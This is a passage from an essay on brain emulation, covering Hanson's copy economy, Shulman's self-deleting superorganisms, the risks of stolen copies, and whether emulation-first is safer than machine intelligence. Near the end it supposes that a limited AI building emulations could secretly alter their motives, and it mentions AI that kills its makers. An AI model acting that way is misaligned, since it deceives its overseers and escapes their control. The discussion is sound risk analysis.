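If a population is copied from only a few originals, its character depends heavily on chance. At the earlier illustrative rate of 3 ruthless people in every 100, about 3% of a population of billions of different people would be ruthless. If instead thirty people chosen at random each supplied a thirtieth of the population, there would be a 40% chance that nobody was ruthless and a 60% chance that at least one whole lineage was. The members of that lineage would think alike, which might help them act together.

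### Copying until wages fall

Hanson imagines an emulated contract lawyer who does not care whether more people like her exist. Someone offers to pay for a copy. She agrees if she thinks the copy would find its life worth living, which depends on whether it could earn enough to live on and repay the loan for its hardware. Most emulated lawyers might refuse such offers, but the few who accepted would keep making copies until the wage fell to the lowest that any of them would work for.

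Suppose a million lawyers earn $150,000 a year each, clients' total spending on lawyers stays the same as fees fall, and an emulated lawyer costs $10,000 a year to run, including the loan. Dora, Elsa and Fay are equally good emulated lawyers. Dora will make copies only while each can earn more than $80,000 a year, Elsa stops at $30,000 and Fay at $12,000.

| Wage | Lawyers in work | Who is still making copies |
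|---|---|---|
| $150,000 | 1 million | Dora, Elsa and Fay |
| $80,000 | 1.9 million | Elsa and Fay |
| $30,000 | 5 million | Fay |
| $12,000 | 12.5 million | Nobody |

By the end there are more lawyers than ever, and most of them are copies of Fay. Biological lawyers have left the profession because they can't live on $12,000 a year in a rich country. Each copy of Fay earns $2,000 a year more than it costs to run her, and that margin would vanish too if an equally good lawyer would work for $10,000.

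An emulated person without legal training could borrow money to learn the job, so Hanson expects the same thing to happen in most professions. He makes exceptions for creative work, where a family of copies would be handicapped because they would tend to think alike, and for jobs such as cleaning, where early emulations without good bodies would compete badly. Years later he told Gizmodo that one could train a single good lawyer and make a billion copies, and that an economy of emulated workers might double every month. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, also expect that companies could mass-produce emulations as cheap labour soon after the first one is made, though they think emulation may be decades away.

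Hanson is fairly cheerful about this because total wealth would grow. Biological people who owned shares in the firms that lent to emulations could stop working and still get richer, while people who had only their labour to sell would lose. He would rather tax emulated workers and compensate the people who lose than ban copying, although he notes that such a tax would take from poor copies to pay relatively rich humans. The tax would also last only as long as the emulated majority agreed to pay it or couldn't refuse.

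Hanson also opposes delay. If computers were already very cheap when emulation arrived, or if scanning stayed expensive, the first few dozen emulated people would have a long lead in experience, and billions of their copies might fill almost every job.

### Which values would spread

Natural selection can change the values of a biological population, but it takes many generations. Hanson's example is the Hutterites, a religious group in the United States whose families averaged nine children for a century. Such a group could eventually outnumber everyone else if its children kept its values, but children take years to raise and often disagree with their parents. Emulated people could be copied as adults, so the copies would need no raising and would start with the original's values.

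Small advantages would therefore add up quickly. If two lineages started at equal size and one grew 5% faster in each generation of copying (an illustrative figure), the faster one would be about 130 times as large as the other after 100 generations (1.05¹⁰⁰) and make up over 99% of their combined population. That would take 2,500 years with 25-year human generations, but a little over eight years with monthly copying. With the same advantage, a lineage that began as one person in a million would equal everyone else combined after about 283 generations, or less than 24 years of monthly copying.

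Hanson expects this process to favour capable people who will work for little and who value life even when it is hard. Investors would speed it up by looking for people with extreme and pliable values, who would be the most likely to repay their loans. Some people would think a copy dies when it runs out of money and loses its hardware, while others would think this no worse than forgetting a party because they had been drunk. Hanson also expects evolution to favour the second group, who would take more risks with copies.

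Hanson does not expect people to end up as poor and numerous as possible. A lineage that made copies only because it liked having them would grow fast for a while, then lose to lineages that also invested in skills. Rest that kept workers productive would survive, but "frills" would disappear. Raising children would probably disappear too, because it would be a bad investment when experienced adults were cheap to copy. On the website for his book *The Age of Em* (2016), he acknowledges that emulated people would reject many values we hold dear, but claims they would seem no stranger to us than we would to our ancestors.

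This process doesn't directly reward cruelty, which is some comfort, but it doesn't directly reward concern for strangers either. Lenders want workers who keep agreements and adapt to whatever the job requires, and a lender with bad aims would also want workers who don't ask about those aims. The most numerous emulated people might therefore be harmless on their own but very useful to a tyrant.

### Groups that accept deletion

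Hanson's emulated workers look after themselves and compete with their own copies. Carl Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) argues that competition would favour much tighter groups, which it calls superorganisms, because their members accept deletion and so would outproduce people who insist on surviving.

One advantage comes from copying people at their best. Human workers get tired, bored and distracted, and they sleep. The owner of an emulation could save it at its sharpest, copy it for each short task, and delete the copy when the task was done. If someone wrote, say, ten pages in her best hour but averaged two an hour over the whole day and night, this would multiply her output by five. Shulman expects a gain of severalfold on any task that takes less than about an hour. For longer tasks, the owner could have a copy learn the background, save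 it again, and split the remaining work among further copies.

Deletion would also make education faster. A group could teach thousands of copies in different ways, keep the best student as the template for the next round, and delete the rest. It could test simulated drugs or surgery in the same way. Most of these changes would do harm, but a group that could delete the failed copies would need only an occasional success. Copies who did not want to die would resist being deleted.

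The same methods could produce workers whom a group could trust. Every copy starts with the saved person's motives, so researchers could learn how loyal that person was by putting copies through psychological tests and staged situations and by examining the software directly. The copies might still undergo value drift, meaning their values change for reasons other than good argument. Members of a superorganism would prevent this by agreeing to be deleted after a short time and replaced with fresh copies.

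If each copy had a 1% chance of turning disloyal in any week (an illustrative figure), about 41% would be disloyal after a year. If every copy were replaced weekly with a new one made from a tested template, about 1% would be disloyal at the end of any week. Replacement would not help if the template had a flaw that the tests missed, because every new copy would have it too.

Shulman thinks some people alive today would accept these terms. In a 2009 survey of philosophers, more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys her body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. Someone with a broad view of survival might see deletion as losing one day's memories. Others might accept death for a cause, like a soldier who would die for her country a hundred million times if other copies could carry on her projects. Even someone who cared only about her own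 future copies would want those copies to care about one another, and might use training to make sure they did.

Once wages were close to the cost of running a copy, a group with a modest advantage could outbid everyone else for hardware. Self-interested emulated people who lived on wages could then no longer afford the hardware they need to run. A country could ban such groups, but if another country allowed them and its economy doubled every few weeks, that country might soon have most of the world's economic and military power. Other countries would then have reason to drop their bans.

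### A war that nobody minds losing people in

Superorganisms might also be more willing to fight. Shulman imagines two powers, each able to destroy the other completely by striking first, though retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's people. If the attackers are self-interested, each faces a 90% chance of death, so fear of retaliation should deter them from striking. A superorganism would lose 90% of its copies, but it could replace them after building new hardware, and it would view the loss much like its ordinary deletions.

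At Hanson's rate of one doubling a month, an attacker reduced to a tenth of its size would recover in a little over three months. The example seems convincing when only two powers exist. With three equal powers, the attacker would end up a tenth the size of the one that stayed out of the war, and would remain so if both then grew at the same rate. Even a superorganism that did not mind losing its members would not want a rival to control the world. The attacker might also gain little if its first strike had destroyed most of what the victim owned.

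### One authority over everyone

Shulman draws two opposing conclusions about the long-term danger. Both concern what Bostrom calls a singleton, a single top-level decision-making authority that can stop any rival from arising.

Superorganisms would make a singleton easier to create. A government could staff its army, police and bureaucracy with billions of copies of one loyal person, and replace them with fresh copies before their opinions changed. It could assign a copy to watch each resident. Shulman points out that such a force could protect a liberal constitution or maintain a permanent tyranny, so superorganisms also raise the risk of a singleton with bad values.

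A singleton could also end ruinous competition by enforcing limits on every group. Without such limits, when a small advantage decides which groups survive, each group will be tempted to try alterations that raise output but risk madness or a change of values, because rivals may try them first. Shulman fears that after enough rounds of this the population might contain nothing that earlier humans or emulated people would have valued. In space, groups that used nearly all their resources to expand could outrun groups that used some of them to live well.

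He also thinks rivals could build this authority by treaty. Suppose two governments, each made up of copies of a different person, agree to ban a dangerous technology, but neither trusts the other's inspectors. The governments form joint teams of copies from both sides. The teams run inside a program that protects them from tampering and whose code anyone can read, and every member has a separate way to raise the alarm. Their messages are short and public, so it is hard to hide secret signals in them. After each inspection, the program returns the inspectors to an earlier saved state, so they forget any secrets they saw. Each country can then let them in without giving its rival information for an attack.

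Treaties often fail because inspectors are also spies, and the most attractive part of Shulman's proposal is that it addresses this problem. But the proposal needs computers that neither side can secretly control, and the inspectors would be only as honest as the two people the governments had copied. Shulman therefore recommends carefully selecting, testing and cultivating the earliest emulations, in the hope that later groups, and any singleton they formed, would inherit benevolent characters.

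### Hanson's reply

Hanson replied to Shulman in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He thinks Shulman assumes that a mind's values are like a small file that could be copied throughout a large system with almost no effort. But values may be hard to separate from the rest of a mind. As the parts of a large system adapt to different conditions, their values may change too, and finding and removing the differences could take a lot of work.

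Hanson also doubts that sharing values achieves as much as Shulman supposes. People with identical aims can still coordinate badly. In nature and in human organisations, values are usually more alike within a brain or a small team than across a species or a nation, which suggests that agreement gets harder to maintain as groups grow. If emulation made it easier to share values, Hanson would expect groups with shared values to become somewhat larger than they are now, but he sees no reason for them to cover the world.

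He thinks that making brief copies of a single person would slow innovation. Copies who specialised in different jobs would learn different things, and there may be no easy way to merge them into one mind. For example, if a group's single template scored 80 at each of ten jobs, and a rival had a different specialist for each job who scored 100, the rival would produce 25% more. The group could keep ten specialists as templates, but their values might then drift apart.

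Hanson also does not expect much from tests of loyalty. Evolution and culture have long shaped people to work in close teams, so he suspects that pushing them further in that direction would weaken some other trait, such as mental agility.

Hanson's last objection is that property rights, contracts and trade could provide most of the same gains. Before a copy was made, the original could agree on its behalf that the copy would start with certain resources and end when it could no longer pay for its hardware. Selection would favour people who accepted such deals peacefully, which requires much less than devotion to a superorganism. Emulated people would need property rights anyway, to stop other lineages from robbing or enslaving them, and applying the same rules among copies of one person would take little extra effort. Hanson grants that intensively trained copies of one worker would find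 it a bit easier to agree with one another.

The contract works only if the copy keeps it. A worker with one hour left has nothing to lose by running away, so threats are useless. Hanson's 1994 essay mentions one answer, holding all the copies of a person responsible for what any of them does and letting them insure against the cost. He also expected selection to produce people who hardly minded being deleted. Like the members of Shulman's superorganism, they would be willing to be deleted, but they would lack the members' shared aims.

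Hanson's objections are stronger for the economy, where specialists and new ideas are valuable, than for an army or a police force, where a ruler may care more about obedience than originality. A tyrant could use a superorganism as his guards and leave the economy to competing lineages. Hanson seems right that competition alone would not lead to a single superorganism, but the permanent tyranny Shulman fears would not require one.

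Hanson had seen revolt by emulated people as a risk mainly if society kept them apart. He wrote that short people could kill all the tall people tonight but don't, because some of their best friends are tall and they would wonder who would be next. He therefore thought it unwise to treat emulated people as property and wanted them to live and trade among biological people.

### What competition might remove

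Bostrom worried in a 2004 paper that unrestrained competition among emulations could remove most of what makes life good. As Shulman summarises it, happiness, humour and even conscious experience might largely disappear. This could happen without a tyrant or a war, because minds that devoted less effort to enjoyment would leave more copies.

In comments on *Superintelligence* reproduced in Slate Star Codex Abridged, Scott Alexander agrees with Bostrom and thinks Hanson is far too relaxed. He argues that if agents compete this hard and can edit themselves and one another, they will lose everything that is not as productive as possible, including love, family, art and hobbies. Suppose enjoyment took up 5% of a mind's computing time and contributed nothing to its work. A lineage without it could grow 5% faster, and by the earlier calculation it would make up over 99% of the population after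 100 generations.

The argument depends on editing minds, because selection can only act on differences that already exist. If every person scanned can enjoy a joke, copying alone will not produce people who can't, although it may favour those who joke less. Hanson's 1994 scenario mostly assumes that nobody can make deep changes to minds, and he thought the era of uploads would end once people could. Bostrom's worst outcome would therefore mainly arise later, once engineers can remove parts of a mind and keep the rest working.

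It also assumes that joy makes workers less productive. In people, pleasure helps to direct attention, reward effort and make work bearable, and an emulation without it might stop trying. Bostrom, in *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?* (2017), a republished extract from *Superintelligence*, warns against judging the worker's happiness by imagining ourselves in the job. Most of us would hate to work constantly and never see our families again, but selection might have filled the job with someone who loved it. That person could be content and still care about little besides work, so a world of happy workers might have lost much that other people value.

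### Stolen copies and insecure computers

All these scenarios assume that people control their own files and hardware. Hanson warned in 1994 that pirates who stole a single copy of an emulated person might make millions of illegal copies and torture them into slavery. He expected emulated people to be nervous about security. They might prefer physical bodies with skulls that could destroy their contents on command, and might avoid travelling as data without strong encryption.

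In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) argue that the danger depends heavily on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. Emulation is comparatively safe if owners can protect their computing power, but more likely to destabilise relations between states if thieves can easily take it. A thief who seized a data centre could delete the people running there and use the machines to run copies of his own supporters, enlarging his army while shrinking his enemy's.

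Security also affects whether researchers should publish their methods. Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively favour openness, which they think would make emulation safer if computers can be secure, and perhaps more dangerous if they cannot. They also think emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual. They are less sure that it would help to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understood them, so that there would be more emulated people at the start. These two recommendations can conflict, because in Sandberg's model, waiting for the neuroscience can leave enough cheap computing power to run enormous numbers of copies on the first day.

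Peter Eckersley, then chief computer scientist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, worried that people with dangerous personalities, including sociopaths, might gain power through emulation (Open Philanthropy, *A conversation with Peter Eckersley, May 27, 2015*). He also thought that groups of emulations with reason to fear one another might attack first, and that the fighting could escalate unexpectedly. If hacking favours the attacker, even groups that value every member have an incentive to attack first. He added that lineages bent on reproducing might come to own everything without violence.

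Eckersley pointed out that copying would remove a limit on the power of the rich. A billionaire who is a poor leader usually cannot build a successful organisation, because he has to find, persuade and manage other people. An emulated billionaire could staff an organisation with copies of himself, who would share his goals and need little management, so a thousand times the money could give him a thousand times the capacity.

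Such an organisation would also be vulnerable in an unusual way if an enemy stole a copy of its template. The enemy could try lies, threats and arguments on the copy, restoring the file after each failure, until something worked. The same approach would probably work on every other copy with the same memories. If their owner kept resetting them to prevent value drift, each new copy would face it with no memory of earlier attempts.

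## Whether emulated people would be safer to create first than machine intelligence

A population of copies that compete to work for the lowest wage, and whose files can be stolen, would be dangerous. Machine intelligence might be more dangerous, though, and several researchers have asked whether the world would be safer if emulated people came first. The answer depends on how emulated people would behave, what they would build, and what else the research on emulation might produce.

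### Bostrom's two transitions

Grace's *Superintelligence 27*, part of her summary of Bostrom's book, lists three reasons he considers for thinking that emulations would be safer than machine intelligence. He finds problems with all of them. One reason is that we know how humans behave, so we could predict an emulation better than an unfamiliar mind. But we would know less about an emulation after someone had edited it, and engineers could design a machine to be easy to understand.

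Emulations would also inherit human motives. But a copy might need to be more exact to preserve those motives than to do useful work, and Bostrom is not sure that human nature is a good template. One of Grace's readers suggested learning from elephants, since they neither hunt nor make war, but another replied that elephants kill hundreds of people a year.

Finally, emulations might overtake us more slowly than AI. Sandberg, and Bostrom in *Superintelligence*, suggest that they might surpass us only in speed and numbers. They would also use computers less efficiently than AI, so less spare hardware might be available when they arrive. A slower change would give people longer to respond, but it would give rivals time to catch up, and Bostrom thinks several competing powers would be worse than a singleton. Grace doubts that the change would be slower, because progress in emulation might be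 abrupt.

Bostrom also worries that a world that created emulated people first would go through two dangerous transitions, because emulated scientists would probably then help to build machine intelligence. He expects machine intelligence to be more powerful in the end, since it could have any design, while an emulation has to work the way a brain does. A world that built machine intelligence first, and kept control of it, could develop emulation later with the machine intelligence's protection.

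The second transition, to machine intelligence, might be less dangerous if emulated people already existed. They would be fast and numerous, so a new machine would have a smaller advantage over them than over us, which should make it easier to control. The group that led in emulation might also be far enough ahead to develop machine intelligence without rivals hurrying it. Bostrom thinks emulation would probably make the first transition safer, but he is unsure whether this would outweigh the danger of the second.

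Research on emulation could also go wrong before anyone emulated a person. Bostrom (2014), in *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, predicts that it would probably first lead to "neuromorphic" AI, which borrows some of the brain's methods without copying anyone's brain. He considers this route undesirable because programmers could get such a system to work without understanding it well. Brain-like AI might have much of a person's ability without any human sympathy.

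### Adding up the risks

To see how these dangers combine, suppose that creating machine intelligence first carries a 40% risk of disaster. Creating emulated people first carries a 10% risk, and the machine intelligence they build later carries a 25% risk. All these figures are illustrative. The chance of surviving both transitions is 0.9 × 0.75, or 67.5%, so the total risk is 32.5%. Emulation first is then safer by 7.5 percentage points. But if emulation research sometimes produces brain-like AI instead, and that carries a 50% risk, the advantage shrinks:

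| Chance that the research yields brain-like AI | Total risk |
|---|---|
| 0% | 32.5% |
| 20% | 36% |
| 43% | 40% |
| 70% | 45% |

Pushing for emulation loses its advantage if the research has more than about a 43% chance of producing brain-like AI. The research might also produce neither emulated people nor brain-like AI, in which case machine intelligence arrives as it would have anyway and the risk stays at 40%. Allowing for this, a push for emulation makes the world safer only if it is at least a third more likely to produce emulated people than brain-like AI.

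Bostrom thinks people have more reason to favour emulation if they doubt that humans can control machine intelligence. The arithmetic supports him if emulated scientists always reduce the later danger by the same proportion, as in this example, where it fell from 40% to 25%. If machine intelligence carried an 80% risk without their help, the total risk with emulation first would be 55%. If it carried only a 10% risk, the total with emulation first would be about 16%, because creating emulated people would add more danger than they could remove.

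Grace's summary also includes Kenzi Amodei's objection to Bostrom's case against faster computer hardware. Bostrom thinks the danger of waiting is small compared with the danger of building superintelligence. Amodei pointed out that astronomers can detect about 10²² stars and have seen no sign of a civilisation spreading among them. He inferred that some step on the way to such a civilisation must be very hard, and that if we haven't passed it yet, something may be about to destroy us. The threat is probably not machine intelligence, he argued, because a machine that killed its makers and spread through space would be as visible as they would have been. A reader replied that a machine could destroy its makers without spreading through space. If Amodei is right, waiting decades for emulation would be riskier than Bostrom supposes.

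### Emulated people as designers of machine intelligence

In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk about joint work with Shulman, Salamon accepts that emulation would be a temporary stage, since if human researchers can design machine intelligence, emulated researchers can do it faster. She lists extinction, totalitarianism, and an explosive growth in machine intelligence, which people either control or do not, as conditions in which the world might settle permanently. She thinks passing through emulation would probably improve our chances of reaching a good one.

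Her main reason is that emulation could give researchers more time to work on safety. The United States had the atomic bomb four years before anyone else. If a country had a similar lead in emulation and ran its researchers at a thousand times human speed, they would have 4,000 years to work before a rival caught up. She also expects emulated people to take a longer view, since they might live indefinitely and would already have lived through one enormous technological change.

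The 4,000 years would be less useful if the researchers had to learn by experiment. A month-long AI training run would seem to them to take 83 years, and they could complete only 48 such runs, one after another, before the lead ended, the same number as biological researchers. They would have far longer to think about each result, though, which would help a great deal if making AI safe is mainly a matter of theory. Salamon thinks emulated researchers could also keep closer track of the AI programs they were testing, because computers would seem slow to them.

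Researchers could test an emulated person repeatedly from the same saved state, as in Shulman's superorganisms. Salamon suggests then giving that person a carefully limited role. She compares this arrangement to the Panopticon, a prison designed so that a guard could watch any inmate at any time, and acknowledges that moral objections might prevent it.

Salamon is least sure whether anyone could make emulation come first. Emulation needs faster computers, better brain scans and a better understanding of what the scans mean, all of which would speed up brain-like AI too.

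### Eth's comparison of three paths

Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, compares AI built from scratch, brain-like AI and emulation, and concludes that emulation would be best to achieve first. He argues that designers of AI built from scratch would have to express human values such as fairness in terms a machine could use, while an emulation would already have them. Brains also tolerate small faults, and psychologists know how to look for antisocial tendencies in people.

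Eth thinks a bad emulation would be easier to stop than a bad machine, because billions of people already have human-level intelligence and none has taken over the world. But none of those people could copy themselves, so this is only mildly reassuring.

He expects the first emulated people to be more ethical than average, because most people would rather emulate someone better than themselves than someone worse. He admits that unethical people might pay for their own emulation, and that in a competitive economy like the one Hanson describes, profit would probably matter more than ethics. But Hanson's emulated workers would make fewer mistakes and cooperate better, which might help them build machine intelligence safely, though their firms might take less care in order to build it first.

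Eth also thinks emulated people could help teach a machine human values. Some researchers propose that AI learn these values by watching people and receiving their feedback, but people can give only so much feedback in a day. Emulated people running at high speed could give far more. He adds that biological humans would be less likely to make machine intelligence safe if even emulated people could not.

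Eth plots the safety of AI against its similarity to the human brain as a J-shaped curve. On this curve, AI built from scratch is moderately safe. Safety falls as designs become more brain-like, because they get messier and harder to align, then rises steeply near an exact copy, because a copy would have human values. He therefore wants research that favours emulation over brain-like AI, particularly tiny probes that could record activity inside the connections of a living brain. He thinks emulation is unlikely without these probes, though he acknowledges that they would also help neuroscientists in general.

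### Stopping part of the way

An unfinished emulation project would leave its results at the bottom of Eth's curve. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, an essay on LessWrong, uses a similar point to oppose all such research. Its author would welcome a true emulation, who might be able to protect humanity from machine intelligence. But to emulate a person, researchers would first have to understand the workings of many parts of the brain, and AI developers could use that knowledge to build more powerful systems. The author thinks that solving anywhere from 5% to 95% of the problem would be quite bad, and that most projects that made progress would stop within that range.

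Filling gaps in an emulation with machine learning could add to the danger. If engineers did not know how some part of the brain worked, they could train a substitute until the whole model performed well, but good performance would not show that the substitute worked like the original. The model might act like a particular person for half a minute, then become steadily stranger as it learned by rules that no human brain uses.

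Sandberg was less worried. Wiley (2019), in *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety*, reports that Sandberg and Randal Koene concluded, at a workshop held by an organisation Koene founded, that emulation research might not help AI developers very much. Wiley suggests this is because emulation may depend more on reproducing what neurons do than on understanding why a network of them is intelligent.

A commenter on the essay thought it was impractical to copy a brain without understanding it. The commenter wrote that simulating every transistor in a chip is so slow that the fastest modern computer could not run *Pong*, a video game from 1972, at normal speed. If the same is true of brains, a practical emulation would require the understanding that makes the research dangerous.

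The same commenter defended one part of the research, mapping the brain's wiring. In this account, the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, runs a fairly uniform learning method that would be dangerous to give to AI developers. Human drives come instead from a few thousand small groups of neurons with particular jobs, such as tracking loneliness. Scientists study about ten of these groups carefully each year, so 3,000 would take 300 years. A wiring map of the whole brain could show which groups to study first, and might help researchers build an AI with something like compassion. The essay's author replied that the essay mainly argued against projects that aim at a complete emulation, and was unsure whether mapping alone would help AI developers. I find the case for mapping fairly persuasive, because a map could be useful even if nobody ever emulates a person.

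### Competing with minds that have no human limits

Even if emulated people came first, they might not stay ahead for long. At the workshop that Wiley describes, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on AI safety, said that using emulation to keep up with AI would be like helping horses compete with cars. *Should We Shred Whole-Brain Emulation?* proposes that emulation would hardly be a separate stage, since something more productive would become available almost as soon as emulation existed.

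For example, one company might employ only faithful emulations while its rival built minds that could hold a million things in mind at once, compared with about seven for a person. The rival would win at most kinds of work. Emulated people could alter themselves to compete, but Tallinn worried that giving up part of their humanity might bring some other advantage, leading to very capable emulations that were not quite human. The second transition could then happen through many small edits, without anyone deciding to build a machine intelligence.

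This is a strong objection to relying on emulated people as permanent guardians. It is weaker against Salamon's proposal, because her researchers would need to stay ahead only until they had built a safe machine. They might also have enough power at the start to ban reckless designs. But a ban would be hard to maintain if any company could gain a large advantage by secretly breaking it.

### What remains now that AI is far ahead

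Most of these arguments date from a time when emulation seemed to have some chance of coming first. Nobody has emulated even a mouse, and according to Asimov Press, only a few hundred researchers work on brain emulation. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo, puts human emulation decades away unless human-level AI arrives first and speeds up the work. It forecasts such AI within twenty years and probably within ten.

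Even very capable AI would probably need a year or more to produce an emulated person. Neurons grown for experiments take one to three months to mature, researchers would want to test the method on mice, and scanning a human brain would take further months. The first emulated person would need 10,000 to 40,000 advanced AI chips, cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour to run, and think at no more than about five times human speed. At that speed, Salamon's four-year lead would give emulated people 20 years of subjective time instead of 4,000. By one estimate, 1% of the world's AI chips in 2027 could run about 50 emulated people.

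The memo also gives reasons to doubt that emulated people would be trustworthy. If the rules for how an emulation's neurons change over hours and days were slightly wrong, its emotions and personality might be altered, like those of someone who had taken drugs for years. An error that small could be hard to detect in a short test. The author thinks developers may understand an AI better than an emulation, because they can inspect the AI and will have put far more effort into testing it.

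These figures are rough. The author wrote the memo with help from Anthropic's Claude, which wrote most of the appendices containing the detailed estimates. A much cheaper way to run an emulation would change the conclusions, though the author doubts that even a simplified emulation could compete with AI designed for the same job. By one estimate, spending $100 million on emulation research now would bring human-level AI forward by only about a day. So Bostrom's fear that emulation research would produce dangerous brain-like AI may matter less now that developers have made so much progress without copying the brain.

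### Emulation during a pause

According to the memo, emulation could make a large difference only if governments agreed to halt the development of more powerful AI. The memo gives a 10% chance that emulated people would be useful and, if they were, a 10% chance of such a halt, so the chance of both is 1%. The two 10% figures are guesses, but they show how much depends on the halt.

The timing of the halt also matters. If a halt had a 10% chance of collapsing each year (an illustrative figure), it would have about a 7% chance of lasting 25 years but an 81% chance of lasting two. A halt that began now would probably collapse before anyone had emulated a person. One that began when AI could do the neuroscience but could not yet take over might last long enough. Salamon mentioned this sequence, in which a limited and partly controlled AI helps create emulated people, who then design a better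 AI.

Someone would have to trust the limited AI to build the emulations, and the agents of 2026 do not show reliable restraint. An AI with the goal of influencing the future could slightly alter the emulated people's motives while building them, and a human expert might not be able to tell a deliberate change from a copying error. The plan therefore needs either an AI that is already fairly trustworthy or a way for people to check its work on billions of neurons.

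Long delays would also lead to more deaths if advanced AI would bring cures. According to Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development*, Bostrom weighs the risk of extinction against the deaths that superintelligence might prevent in a later analysis, and usually finds that the best delay is between a few months and a few years. That could be enough time to develop emulation with AI's help, but not without it.

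### Making people smarter instead

In 2014 Bostrom suggested that the most attractive path might be to improve biological people first, through genetic engineering and better institutions. He expected smarter people to build machine intelligence sooner, but thought having more competent people in charge would be worth that. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares revived the idea in 2025, in connection with their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They want humanity to stop building superintelligence, and think enhancing human intelligence is feasible. On the book's website, *Why would making humans smarter help?* argues that people a step or two beyond Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann might learn to notice their own rationalisations and stop expecting clever ideas to work when they won't. This would help when a single mistake could be fatal.

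*Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence*, a comment on LessWrong, argues that genetic methods are too slow. The commenter doubts that someone with an IQ of 200 could control an AI with an IQ of 2,000, and thinks implants that added useful computing to the brain would require the same technology as superintelligence. Emulation, in the commenter's view, is the most likely of the three to work if the world holds off on building superintelligence in the meantime. The IQ gap seems to matter less than the comment suggests, because enhanced researchers would need to get the AI's design right before switching it on, not outwit it afterwards.

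The objection about speed is harder to answer. A child from a genetically selected embryo would take about 25 years to grow up and train as a researcher, so this method would require about as long a halt as unaided emulation. Enhancing adults would be faster, if anyone finds a way to do it.

The commenter who defended brain mapping also argued that enhanced people would be better at making AI both more powerful and safer, so they might leave us in much the same position. A halt would also help with this problem, because it could forbid work on more powerful AI while allowing work on safety, although the two can be hard to separate.

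Enhanced people would probably be easier to hold to account than emulated ones. Someone with an improved biological brain could not copy herself or think a thousand times faster than a judge, and police could still physically arrest her. But she would still have ordinary human motives, and if enhancement went much further than Yudkowsky and Soares suggest, she might escape the law in the way Dearnaley fears.

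## Whether the future should belong to human successors

Enhanced people would be our descendants, and each emulated person would begin as a copy of a particular person. Many people would rather leave the future to either group than to machine intelligence, even if all three were equally safe. Human descent might matter in itself, or only because it usually comes with something else, such as shared values or the capacity to feel.

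### Machines as descendants

In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), Hanson argues that AIs are "literally our descendants", not outsiders. He defines a person's "genes" as whatever parts of them shape their own and their descendants' behaviour, and argues that for at least ten thousand years most human genes have been in culture rather than DNA. He says developers are now giving AIs our tendencies towards laughter, friendship, music and law, which AIs will tend to pass on when they help to build better ones. He concludes that anyone whose instincts tell them to fight AIs is making an evolutionary mistake.

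He compares people who fear AI to someone who wants to keep everybody on Earth because people in space would one day outnumber those who stayed. Once both groups existed, each might sensibly take its own side. But before anyone lives in space, he sees no general reason to favour one kind of descendant over another.

The appeal to evolution is weak, because natural selection also favours having as many surviving children as possible, and people who use contraception are not doing anything wrong. Hanson's wide definition of descent also gives him less support than he needs, because if machines are our descendants by inheriting laughter and law, a machine that inherited neither would not be one. Carlsmith thinks Hanson moves too quickly from the claim that AIs will fit into the human economy to the claim that they will have values like ours. Matthew Barnett's *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned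 AIs* quotes a similar doubt from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who finds it just as accurate to compare AIs to corporations as to children. Christiano imagines an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe and maximising something like profit.

### Descendants who reject our values

Hanson has a better argument about human descendants. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, on Overcoming Bias, he assumes that human cultures can vary enormously, that they have changed at roughly the pace of technology and the economy, and that this pace will probably rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. If so, our descendants would soon have values we dislike, even without AI.

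Suppose, for illustration, that people drop a tenth of their inherited values every century. About 35% would remain after a thousand years (0.9¹⁰). If values changed fifty times faster, this would take twenty years, so people would live to see it, and the young who no longer shared their values would be more powerful than they were. Hanson's 2012 comment on *Intelligence Explosion* describes the same conflict between generations whose lives overlap. He thinks that if no generation has controlled its descendants' values, we should not demand such control over machine descendants.

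One reader who replied to Hanson objected that new generations rarely have both the power and the wish to exterminate their ancestors. But Hanson himself says the peaceful retirement he hopes for is far from assured if culture changes so fast.

Others doubt that human values change as deeply as he claims. In Frank Lantz's *Tales from the Drift Wars*, a speaker called Katja says that people have kept a core of values, such as enjoying happiness, while others came and went. Another speaker, Robin, answers that the ancients cared little about happiness compared with us. Aristotle could support either speaker, since he reported that nearly everyone called happiness the highest good but that they disagreed about what it was.

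Carlsmith grants Hanson's facts for the sake of argument but denies that Hanson's conclusion follows. Our being glad that the ancient Greeks did not make us more Greek proves little, because almost everyone is glad to have the values they have. Beings who wanted to maximise suffering would be glad that we had not interfered with their values. Carlsmith prefers to ask whether the Greeks would be glad if they fully understood us. Perhaps someone could have persuaded Aristotle that slavery was wrong, in which case he would have been mistaken by his own standards to preserve it. But Hanson says that reason had little to do with most changes in values. If so, the Greeks might have been horrified by us even after reflection, and would have had grounds for wanting more influence over their descendants.

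Hanson sometimes describes influencing successors' values as brainwashing. Carlsmith replies by imagining a boulder rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who wants only paperclips. Diverting it to a button that will create Bill, who has ordinary moral principles, would not brainwash Sally, because she would never have existed. Carlsmith still feels uneasy about choosing other people's values in this way, but his example shows that shaping a successor before it exists differs from altering one that already has its own values. Humans cannot fully determine their successors' characters, but parents cannot fully determine their children's either, and they still teach them not to hit people.

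### What would make a successor worth having

Scott Alexander's *Should The Future Be Human?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024) opens with a quarrel between Elon Musk and Google co-founder Larry Page, who reportedly called Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans to future digital life. Alexander can imagine siding with either man, depending on what replaces humans. He would not call it a catastrophe if robots remembered us fondly and filled the galaxy with strange art, factories and political squabbles, but he would if an unconscious machine killed us, destroyed our records and made paperclips.

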